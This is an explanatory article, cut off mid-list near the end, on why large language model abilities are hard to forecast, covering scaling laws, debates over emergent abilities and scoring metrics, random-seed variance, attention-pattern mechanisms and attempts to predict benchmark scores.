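# Why the capabilities of large language models are hard to predict, and what testing on sampled inputs can establish

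## What about a language model can be predicted, and what cannot?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question or the start of a document, and produces a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training and a chat window. The rules a model uses to translate a sentence or add two numbers form during training. Developers don't write these rules, and they find out afterwards what the model can do.

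Before a training run begins, a developer can forecast fairly accurately how well the model will predict text on average. It is much harder to forecast whether the model will be able to do a particular task, or how it will respond to a request that nobody has tried on it. Developers therefore learn most of what they know about a model by running it on a sample of inputs and generalising from the results. Companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding about a model's release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

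### How a model learns and answers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averaged about 0.7 of a word in GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text over weeks or months. At each position in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the correct token slightly more probable. The error at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the error is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The pretraining loss is the average of these errors. A model that gave equal probability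 to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8.

Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of the answers they want and reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in ability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. Forecasts based on pretraining loss therefore cover only part of what makes a current model good at a task.

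To answer a prompt, a trained model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same model can answer the same prompt correctly one time and incorrectly the next.

### What a scaling law predicts

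A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's loss to the resources that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, where data was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in this way:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, and its exact value has no fundamental meaning. The relation is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor changes the loss by the same proportion whatever the starting N. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar formulas for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Because these exponents are small, large reductions in loss require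 enormous increases in scale. By the compute formula, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, so a developer can fit the formula to small, cheap models and use it to predict the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

The scaling law is still a fitted curve. A common version, L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), adds a floor, where C is compute (or size or data) and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents this version and treats the law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ between sets of experiments. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer that later fits have also replaced the specific 2020 trend, though the general idea has survived.

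A more serious limit is that the formula predicts only the model's loss, and we can't work out from a loss of 1.9 which abilities the model will have. A predicted loss also doesn't guarantee that people will want to use the model. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws implied it should.

### Smooth on average, abrupt in particular

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, put the predictable and the unpredictable side by side. Writing at the AI company Anthropic, they attributed four features to large models:

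- Smooth general scaling: loss falls predictably as models grow, and models with lower loss tend, loosely, to do better on many tasks.
- Abrupt specific scaling: performance on one particular task can stay near zero across a long range of sizes and then climb steeply.
- Open-ended inputs: users can type anything, so an ability or a fault may go unnoticed until somebody happens on the input that brings it out.
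- Open-ended outputs: even when the input is fixed, the response is hard to foresee.

A language model's individual replies can be hard to predict even when its outputs are regular in aggregate. One paper describes asking an assistant built on a 52-billion-parameter model to say something offensive. The assistant listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the details wrong. In the same paper, the toxicity of generated text rose smoothly with model size, so a developer could have extrapolated the trend without being able to predict which replies would be toxic.

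The best-known case of abrupt scaling is GPT-3's arithmetic. OpenAI wrote 2,000 random problems of the form "What is 556 plus 497?", with both numbers between 0 and 999, and gave them to models of several sizes along with a few worked examples. Only the exact answer counted. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, got 80%. OpenAI searched the training data for the test problems and found matches for only 17 of the 2,000, so memorization does not explain the result. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was doing an imperfect version of something like addition.

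The 2020 results are now out of date, and the model sizes in them were never thresholds for arithmetic in general. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and these scored between 98.5% and 100% on three-digit addition. Their problems were easier, since none required carrying. Even so, models of roughly the size that had failed almost completely in 2020 could now do most of the task, so the improvement came from something other than parameter count.

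OpenAI tested no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the figures don't show whether performance jumped suddenly or rose steeply but gradually over that range. Some researchers dispute that the underlying skill jumped at all, because the scoring gave no credit for an answer with two of its three digits right.

If the jump was real, it could have happened while the loss fell smoothly because, as Ganguli and colleagues point out, any one task is a tiny part of everything the model predicts. The loss is an average over all tokens, so each kind of text counts only in proportion to how much of it there is. Suppose the answers to addition problems make up one token in 100,000, and a larger model cuts its loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1, going from near-ignorance to near-mastery. That improvement lowers the overall loss by 0.000029. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues,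 extended to GPT-3's sizes, gives a fall of about 0.35 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, some 12,000 times as much, so the improvement in addition would not be visible in the loss curve.

The smooth loss curve may be the sum of many sudden steps. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recounts a result from earlier theoretical work that if a model has to learn many separate tasks, and the frequencies of those tasks follow a power law, with a few very common tasks and a long tail of rare ones, then the total loss also follows a power law. The model may learn each task suddenly, but there are so many tasks, learned at so many different scales, that the total loss falls smoothly. Whether real language models learn this way is unsettled.

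This shows that jumps are compatible with a smooth average, but not that they must occur, or where. Ganguli and colleagues say that nobody knows when or why they occur, and compare the problem to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

Loss does carry some information about particular abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if the mix of pretraining data stays the same. But the curve linking loss to ability varies greatly from task to task, and on some tasks performance gets worse for a while as the loss improves. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted a simple power law directly to accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks, with the ratio of training tokens to parameters held fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*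 (2026), published a month later, still describes reliable prediction of task performance as an open problem.

### What a model can do and what it does

A model's test score depends on how the model is used. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition dropped from 80% to 65.5% when the prompt contained one worked example instead of several. The effect persists in later models. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of a set of hard multiplications right when it was free to reason at length, but 14.2% when its reasoning was set to the minimum. So GPT-5 can multiply, but a user with the minimal setting on will usually get a wrong answer to problems like these.

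Capability here means what a model can do given some prompt, set of tools or further training, and behaviour means what it does on the inputs it actually receives. A model may have a capability that hardly any user sees, so a developer who has watched it behave well for a month has learned little about what more skilled users could get it to do.

With that distinction in place, the complaint that language models are unpredictable turns out to cover three separate questions.

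One question is what abilities a model will have if nobody has trained it yet. In 2019, an example was whether a model with 175 billion parameters would be able to add. Scaling laws help answer this question indirectly, by predicting the model's loss.

Anyone with access to a finished model can test which abilities it has, but they may not find the prompt that works. A successful test proves that the model has the ability, but a failed one proves much less, as CSET says of evaluations in general.

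The third question is how a finished model will behave on an input that nobody has tried. It stays open even when the other two have good answers. If a forecaster in 2019 had predicted GPT-3's score exactly, they would have known that about 1,600 of the 2,000 answers would be right, but not whether the answer to 556 plus 497 would be among them.

People often confuse predicting a model's abilities with predicting its behavior. They may treat accurate forecasts of benchmark scores as evidence that a model's conduct is under control, or conclude from a chatbot's surprising reply that its abilities were impossible to foresee.

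### Notation

The elicitation probability q(x) is the chance that a model shows a given behaviour, such as giving a wrong sum or revealing a password, when it answers the input x once. The input is everything the model receives before it answers. This probability is usually strictly between 0 and 1 because the software picks tokens at random. If the software always took the most probable token instead, q(x) would be 0 or 1 for nearly every input.

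D_test is the mixture, or distribution, of inputs in an evaluation, and D_use is the distribution of inputs the model receives after release. The behaviour rate r is the average of q(x) over a stated distribution, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

Take an invented model and let the behaviour be a wrong sum:

| Kind of input | q(x) | Share of D_test | Share of D_use |
|---|---|---|---|
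| Sum in digits, no carrying | 0.01 | 90% | 50% |
| Sum in digits, with carrying | 0.20 | 10% | 40% |
| Sum written out in words | 0.50 | 0% | 10% |

Over D_test, r = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029, so the model gets about 3% of the test sums wrong. Over D_use, r = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.135, so users see errors more than four times as often. The model and every q(x) are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mixture of inputs. The test contained none of the inputs on which the model does worst.

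An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread. A rate of 0.029 could come from a model that has a 2.9% chance of failing on each sum, or from one that always fails on 2.9% of sums and never on the rest. A user who asks the second model one of the sums it fails on will get a wrong answer every time.

A tester does not observe q(x) or r directly. The tester draws a number of inputs from D_test, usually collects one answer to each, and counts the answers that a grader, either a person or another model, marked as showing the behaviour.

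## Do new abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it seem so?

GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition became a standard example of an emergent ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the term its usual definition, an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. They added that extrapolating the scores of smaller models would not have predicted such an ability. On a graph of score against scale, the line stays at the level of random guessing until models reach some size, then climbs well above it.

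The flat part of that line could mean that the small models have learned nothing about the task, in which case testing them gives a developer no warning of what a larger model will do. It could also mean that they are improving but the test is too coarse to show it.

### The evidence for jumps

Wei and colleagues collected results from five families of models and plotted them against training compute. On a set of arithmetic problems, Google's LaMDA models followed a pattern similar to GPT-3's, scoring close to zero until training compute reached about 10²³ operations. Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, showed a similar pattern. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

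Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the full-sized GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested, so the lack of improvement up to GPT-3's size was not a permanent limit.

As with arithmetic, the model size at which other abilities appear isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) had not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

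*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also anticipates the main objection, that a test counting only exact answers can hide small improvements as they build up. On six tasks with apparent jumps, the paper reports that the loss on the correct answer was already falling among small models whose scores were still flat. But it considers exact-answer scoring an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model has no long answer to get exactly right.

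### How scoring can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made that objection into a general theory. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number right out of five | Chance that all five are right (p⁵) |
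|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 90% |

The model gets more than twice as many tokens right in the second row as in the first, but its exact-match score barely changes. In the third row, it gets two more tokens right than in the second, and the score rises by 56 percentage points. The effect is stronger with longer answers. For a 20-token answer, the score is about one in a million at p = 0.5, 12% at p = 0.9 and 67% at p = 0.98.

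This is consistent with scaling laws. If a model's error on each token of an answer is ℓ = −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct token, its chance of getting all k tokens right is e^(−kℓ). If ℓ falls smoothly as models grow, the score stays near zero while kℓ is large and climbs once kℓ falls to around 1. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real models' errors aren't independent, so the formula is an approximation.

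Small tests also make abilities seem to appear more suddenly. A model that gets each token right with probability p = 0.2 gets a five-token answer completely right once in 3,125 tries on average. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about 97% of the time, the same as a model that had learned nothing.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. The usual scoring gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option more probability than any other. The correct option's probability could rise from 5% to 45% without earning the point if a wrong option still had 50%. A further rise of a few percentage points could then earn it.

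Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers were four or five digits long. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used exact match again with many more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

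They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that other researchers had searched for emergent abilities. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score described above. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

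Finally, they produced some jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

These experiments show that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model itself. They don't rule out sudden changes, as the paper acknowledges, and it concludes only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper's more cautious wording fits its evidence better.

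### What the objection leaves standing

People often need the whole answer to be right. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 scores well on edit distance because only one digit is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. In the table above, the rise from 3% to 59% means that a model that was almost always wrong is now right more often than not. That matters to a user even if the underlying skill grew steadily.

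The objection does affect whether the jump can be predicted. If p rises smoothly, a developer can measure it in small models, extrapolate it and calculate p⁵ for a large one. But the reanalysis of GPT-3 is weaker evidence on whether p rises smoothly than it first appears, because it includes no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, an even wider gap than in the original test.

Berti and colleagues also object that the graphs from the larger arithmetic test use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They consider the BIG-Bench analysis too strict as well. It used an emergence score that divides the full range of a model family's results by the median step from one size to the next, and by their account a result counted as emergent only if this score was above 100. A family with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at successive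 sizes would have an emergence score of 8.5.

By 2024 other scientists were also saying that the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, as Quanta Magazine reported. The best reply is to find jumps that still appear under a continuous metric, which gives credit for every small improvement. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score based on the overlap between a translation and a reference text. But Schaeffer and colleagues had shown in simulations that BLEU itself changes sharply when the error rate changes a little, so that example doesn't settle whether the ability jumped or only the score did.

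Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, have better evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the researchers also measured the probability the models assigned to the correct option, which stayed flat until the loss fell to the same level.

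Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition helps explain why a small model trained for longer can outperform a large one. But the loss threshold of 2.2 depends on the data and on how the text is split into tokens, so it can't be applied to another developer's models. Scores also climbed gradually once the loss fell below the threshold, so the experiment is clearer evidence of a delayed start than of a sudden leap.

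In the same experiment, the Brier score did improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues warn that this needn't mean the model was getting better at the task. For example, on a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a wrong answer has a Brier score of 2. If it spreads its probability equally over all four options, its score improves to 0.75, although it still can't identify the right one. The smooth Brier curve in the rescoring of LaMDA may likewise partly reflect models becoming less overconfident.

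Averaging scores over easy and hard questions can also hide progress. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in six BIG-Bench datasets by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first got worse and then better. Performance on the easiest questions got better, then worse, then steadily better again. These opposing trends can cancel out and leave the average flat until both groups improve together and the average rises sharply. In that case, a developer who looked at each group separately would have seen plenty of change before the jump.

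A sudden rise in a test score sometimes comes from an ability other than the one the test is meant to measure. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues tested four older families of models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models showed almost no emergent abilities, which suggests that the larger models had become better at learning from such examples.

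### The same model, trained again

A model's score could change if it were trained again with a different random seed, which affects things such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, and the debate so far has treated each size as having one true score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by training the same models hundreds of times.

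The researchers began by training small networks from scratch to add. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so a network that could only handle the lengths it was trained on would fail. To make the task learnable, the researchers added markers showing which digits belonged together and had the networks write the answer backwards, starting with the units. They varied the number of layers and the width of the network, and at each size they trained 200 networks from different random seeds.

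At many sizes, most networks scored either high or low, depending on whether they had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. The share that scored high grew with network size.

Suppose, for example, that a training run that learns a skill scores 90% and one that doesn't scores 5%. At five increasing model sizes, the chance of learning the skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Averaged over many seeds, the score rises by 17 points at each step, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a researcher who trains only one model at each size might record 5%, 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability emerged at the fourth size. Another researcher with different seeds could see the jump at the second size.

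Zhao and colleagues found much the same. The most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score of those runs, mostly rose gradually. On a second task, counting, they could pick out one seed whose scores rose almost linearly as the network grew and another whose scores jumped.

Under exact match, an answer fails if even one token is wrong, so the scoring could have created the two groups. The researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found the two groups.

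They then turned to a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. Pretraining it 80 times would have cost too much. Instead they took the finished model, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this with 80 different random replacements for each mixture:

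- With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 80 models scored close to zero. Guessing would have earned 25%, so these models were failing even to reply with one of the four options.
- With 10%, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better.

The split at 10% persisted when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and according to a statistical test, a single-peaked distribution would produce such a pattern less than one time in 1,000. In the models trained on 5% MMLU questions, separate groups were visible in the loss but not in the accuracy. The pretraining loss of the 80 models, however, formed a single smooth peak. So a developer could have predicted the average error of any one of these models quite well and still not known whether it could answer a multiple-choice question.

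Increasing the model's size had the same effect as adding data. On the 10% mixture, every version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above the guessing level.

However, larger networks can also differ more from one run to the next. In a third experiment, small networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a simpler rule based on word order, which fails on more complex sentences. When 90% of the training sentences were chosen to favour the correct rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on the complex sentences, applying neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were individually more consistent, but most scored 100% and some scored zero.

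Schaeffer and colleagues' theory implies that a continuous metric should show steady improvement, but in these experiments two models of the same size, trained on the same data, could differ sharply on such a metric. The idea that a skill appears at a particular size is also only partly right. There was a minimum size, since networks with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers. But some seeds succeeded at much smaller sizes than most seeds needed, so the size at which a typical run jumps is a poor estimate of the smallest size at which a model could have the ability.

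The right forecast of a large model's abilities may therefore be a probability. A forecast that a model of a certain size has a 70% chance of learning a skill could be accurate, but the developer would still have to train the model to find out whether it learns the skill. At the largest scales, nobody can afford to repeat the run 80 times to check the probability.

No one knows how far this extends to large models. The addition networks were tiny, and the Qwen models had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions before the researchers damaged them. The split there was largely in whether the models relearned the test's format, which few would count as a major new ability. General language modelling also seems less sensitive to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) studied five small models, each pretrained with ten different random seeds, and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions.

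### What changes inside the model

Researchers could use those repeated runs to look for the moment when an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers had saved copies of each model throughout its 143,000 training steps, mostly 1,000 steps apart.

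The researchers gave the models short texts to continue. One listed the digits 1 to 9, then started again and stopped after the second 8, so the correct next token was 9. Others required the model to continue a numbered list, or to work out which of two people in a sentence had received something. For each model, they found the first saved copy that ranked the correct token highest.

On the repeated digits, the smallest models never succeeded with some seeds, while the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters succeeded with all ten. The timing varied by seed, but larger models succeeded earlier on average. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. These models were pretrained from scratch in the ordinary way, so the result also partly addresses the concern about the damaged Qwen models.

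The proposed cause is in attention, the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting. A model has many attention heads, and each assigns weights to the earlier tokens. To continue the repeated digits, one head has to put its weight on the preceding token, and another has to find the place in the first list that should be copied. These patterns are sparse, meaning that nearly all the weight falls on a few tokens. The relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly until the jump, when they changed to these sparse patterns.

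That could be a coincidence of timing, so Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from the first saved copy of the model that succeeded at a task into the last copy that failed. Transplanting the patterns of the 16 heads with the greatest effect recovered most of the difference between the two copies. The earlier copy could already do the rest of the computation but lacked these attention patterns.

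The researchers then built artificial tasks in which they knew the correct pattern. In one, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. Lengthening the rows left the rule unchanged but made the relevant cells harder to find. With rows of 512 cells, a network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the relevant cells, it started learning almost at once. Adding attention heads also helped, which they attributed to each head searching separately for a useful pattern. That would explain why larger models tend to succeed sooner and why success depends partly on luck.

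This is stronger evidence than a bend in a graph of scores, because it identifies a change in the model and shows that the change mattered. But the models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Nobody has shown that the ability to write a working program or plan an experiment similarly depends on a handful of attention patterns forming.

The timing also differed between examples of the same task. A model might learn to repeat one string thousands of steps before another. On a benchmark with hundreds of questions, sudden gains on individual questions could add up to a gradual rise in the score, just as many separate jumps could add up to a smooth loss curve.

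### Gradual progress across many tasks

Across large numbers of tasks and models, performance does seem to change gradually. Berti and colleagues summarise an analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of publicly available models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the pattern Wei and colleagues had described, in which scores stay flat and then jump suddenly. Some curves were wavy, and on a few harder benchmarks scores fell among the largest models.

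In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on text-based job tasks drawn from more than 6,000 descriptions in a US government database of occupations, with experienced workers supplying over 60,000 ratings. Success declined slowly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in the time a person would need. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to above 70%. If AI advanced in "crashing waves", models would instead go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a given length within a short time.

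The ratings in that study were all-or-nothing, with a response counted as a success only if it was usable without edits. Progress still looked smooth because the ratings were averaged over thousands of different tasks. That average may be the right measure for someone planning for AI's effect on employment, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes on individual tasks. Mertens and colleagues also note that earlier work on software and research tasks found success falling much more steeply as tasks got longer.

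### What counts as emergence

Some critics think the argument about jumps misuses the word "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) draws on the study of complex systems, where the word has an older and more demanding meaning. For example, an engineer can predict a fluid's flow from pressure and density without tracking any of its molecules. The fluid's behaviour is emergent because a simpler description, in terms of new quantities, is enough to predict it, and it doesn't have to appear suddenly.

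By this standard, benchmark scores can't establish emergence, whether or not they jump. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until its author writes the last loop, and nobody would call the finished program emergent. They also object to calling a skill emergent just because developers didn't deliberately train it. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters to fit an enormous amount of human writing, so a surprising skill may reflect what was in the text. To show emergence, a researcher would have to find a compact internal representation that the model uses and that explains its behaviour.

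Krakauer and colleagues consider one well-known candidate, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, but later work suggested that this might be many separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues regard the case as unproven. The attention patterns in Pythia are the right type of evidence because they concern the model's internal workings, but they don't provide a simpler description from which one could predict what the model will do.

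*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It is still unclear which of the rest reflect a real change of mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests testing any claimed jump by changing the metric, separating the easy questions from the hard ones, changing the prompt, and looking for a new mechanism inside the model. Berti and colleagues report that hardly any of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have been checked for a new mechanism.

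The stricter meaning would settle a dispute about vocabulary, but it wouldn't tell a developer what the next model will be able to do. Wei and colleagues' definition requires only that small models lack an ability and large ones have it. Their further claim, that nobody could have predicted the ability from smaller models' scores, doesn't follow for every way of measuring those models. A jump in exact-match score from 3% to 59% can be predictable if someone has tracked the probability of each token. Even when an ability improves gradually on average, whether it appears in a particular training run can still depend on chance.

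## How well can a model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

The best-known forecast of a model's abilities appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI used much smaller models to accurately predict its loss and its score on part of a programming test. Researchers have since found out why most abilities are harder to forecast than those two numbers, and have tried several ways to overcome the difficulty.

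### The GPT-4 forecasts

A run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI needed training methods that behaved predictably at every size. It forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. To do this, it fitted the scaling law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without looking at any partial results.

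The programming test was HumanEval, in which a model writes short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed this formula:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α·C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants, which OpenAI estimated from models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The logarithm makes progress visible while pass rates are low. Suppose the typical pass rate is 5% with one thousandth of the final compute and 15% with one hundredth. The left-hand side falls from 3.0 to 1.9, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.63. At the same rate, it would fall to 1.2 with one tenth of the final compute and 0.76 with all of it, which correspond to typical pass rates of 30% and 47%.

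OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The excluded problems limit what the result proves. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore covered skills that the small models already had in a weak form, and the method gives no prediction for a problem that none of them ever solved.

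Forecasts can also fail when a clear trend reverses. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

### From probability to test score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which predictability is lost. They took five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and followed the calculation that turns a model's output into a mark:

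1. Take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Award a point if the correct option has the largest share, and nothing otherwise.

At each step, they measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at step 1. Step 2 leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, so the rank correlation stayed the same. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and step 4 weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead of step 4 did not reverse the drop at step 3. The other benchmarks showed similar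 patterns.

The damage happens at step 3 because that is where the wrong options enter the calculation. Here is an invented question with four options:

| Relative compute | Probability of correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two wrong options | Correct option's share | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 1% | 40% | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 6% | 4% | 50% | 1 |

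The probability of the correct option rises at every step, but the answer is marked right, then wrong, then right again. Real models can behave this way because larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options too, presumably having learned what a plausible answer looks like. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude among questions where the correct option had the same probability.

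Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these ups and downs don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. Averaging can still help with errors that differ from task to task. They cite earlier work by Gadre and colleagues in which scores combined across dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends than scores on individual ones. Averaging helps less if a larger model picks the same kind of plausible wrong answer throughout a test.

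This complicates the remedy for apparent jumps in exact-match scores, which was to extrapolate the probability of each correct token and calculate the score from that. To forecast a multiple-choice score the same way, a developer would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong option separately for every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some regularity in how the probabilities of wrong options change with compute, but they leave open whether anyone could extrapolate it accurately enough.

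### How often task scores follow a trend

A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's score on a task, often from its loss. To see how often such laws work, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by how scores changed as the loss fell. They found six patterns:

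- Predictable: scores improve along a simple curve.
- Inverse: scores get worse.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- Noisy: scores improve, but with a lot of scatter.
- Trendless: scores show no clear relation to loss.
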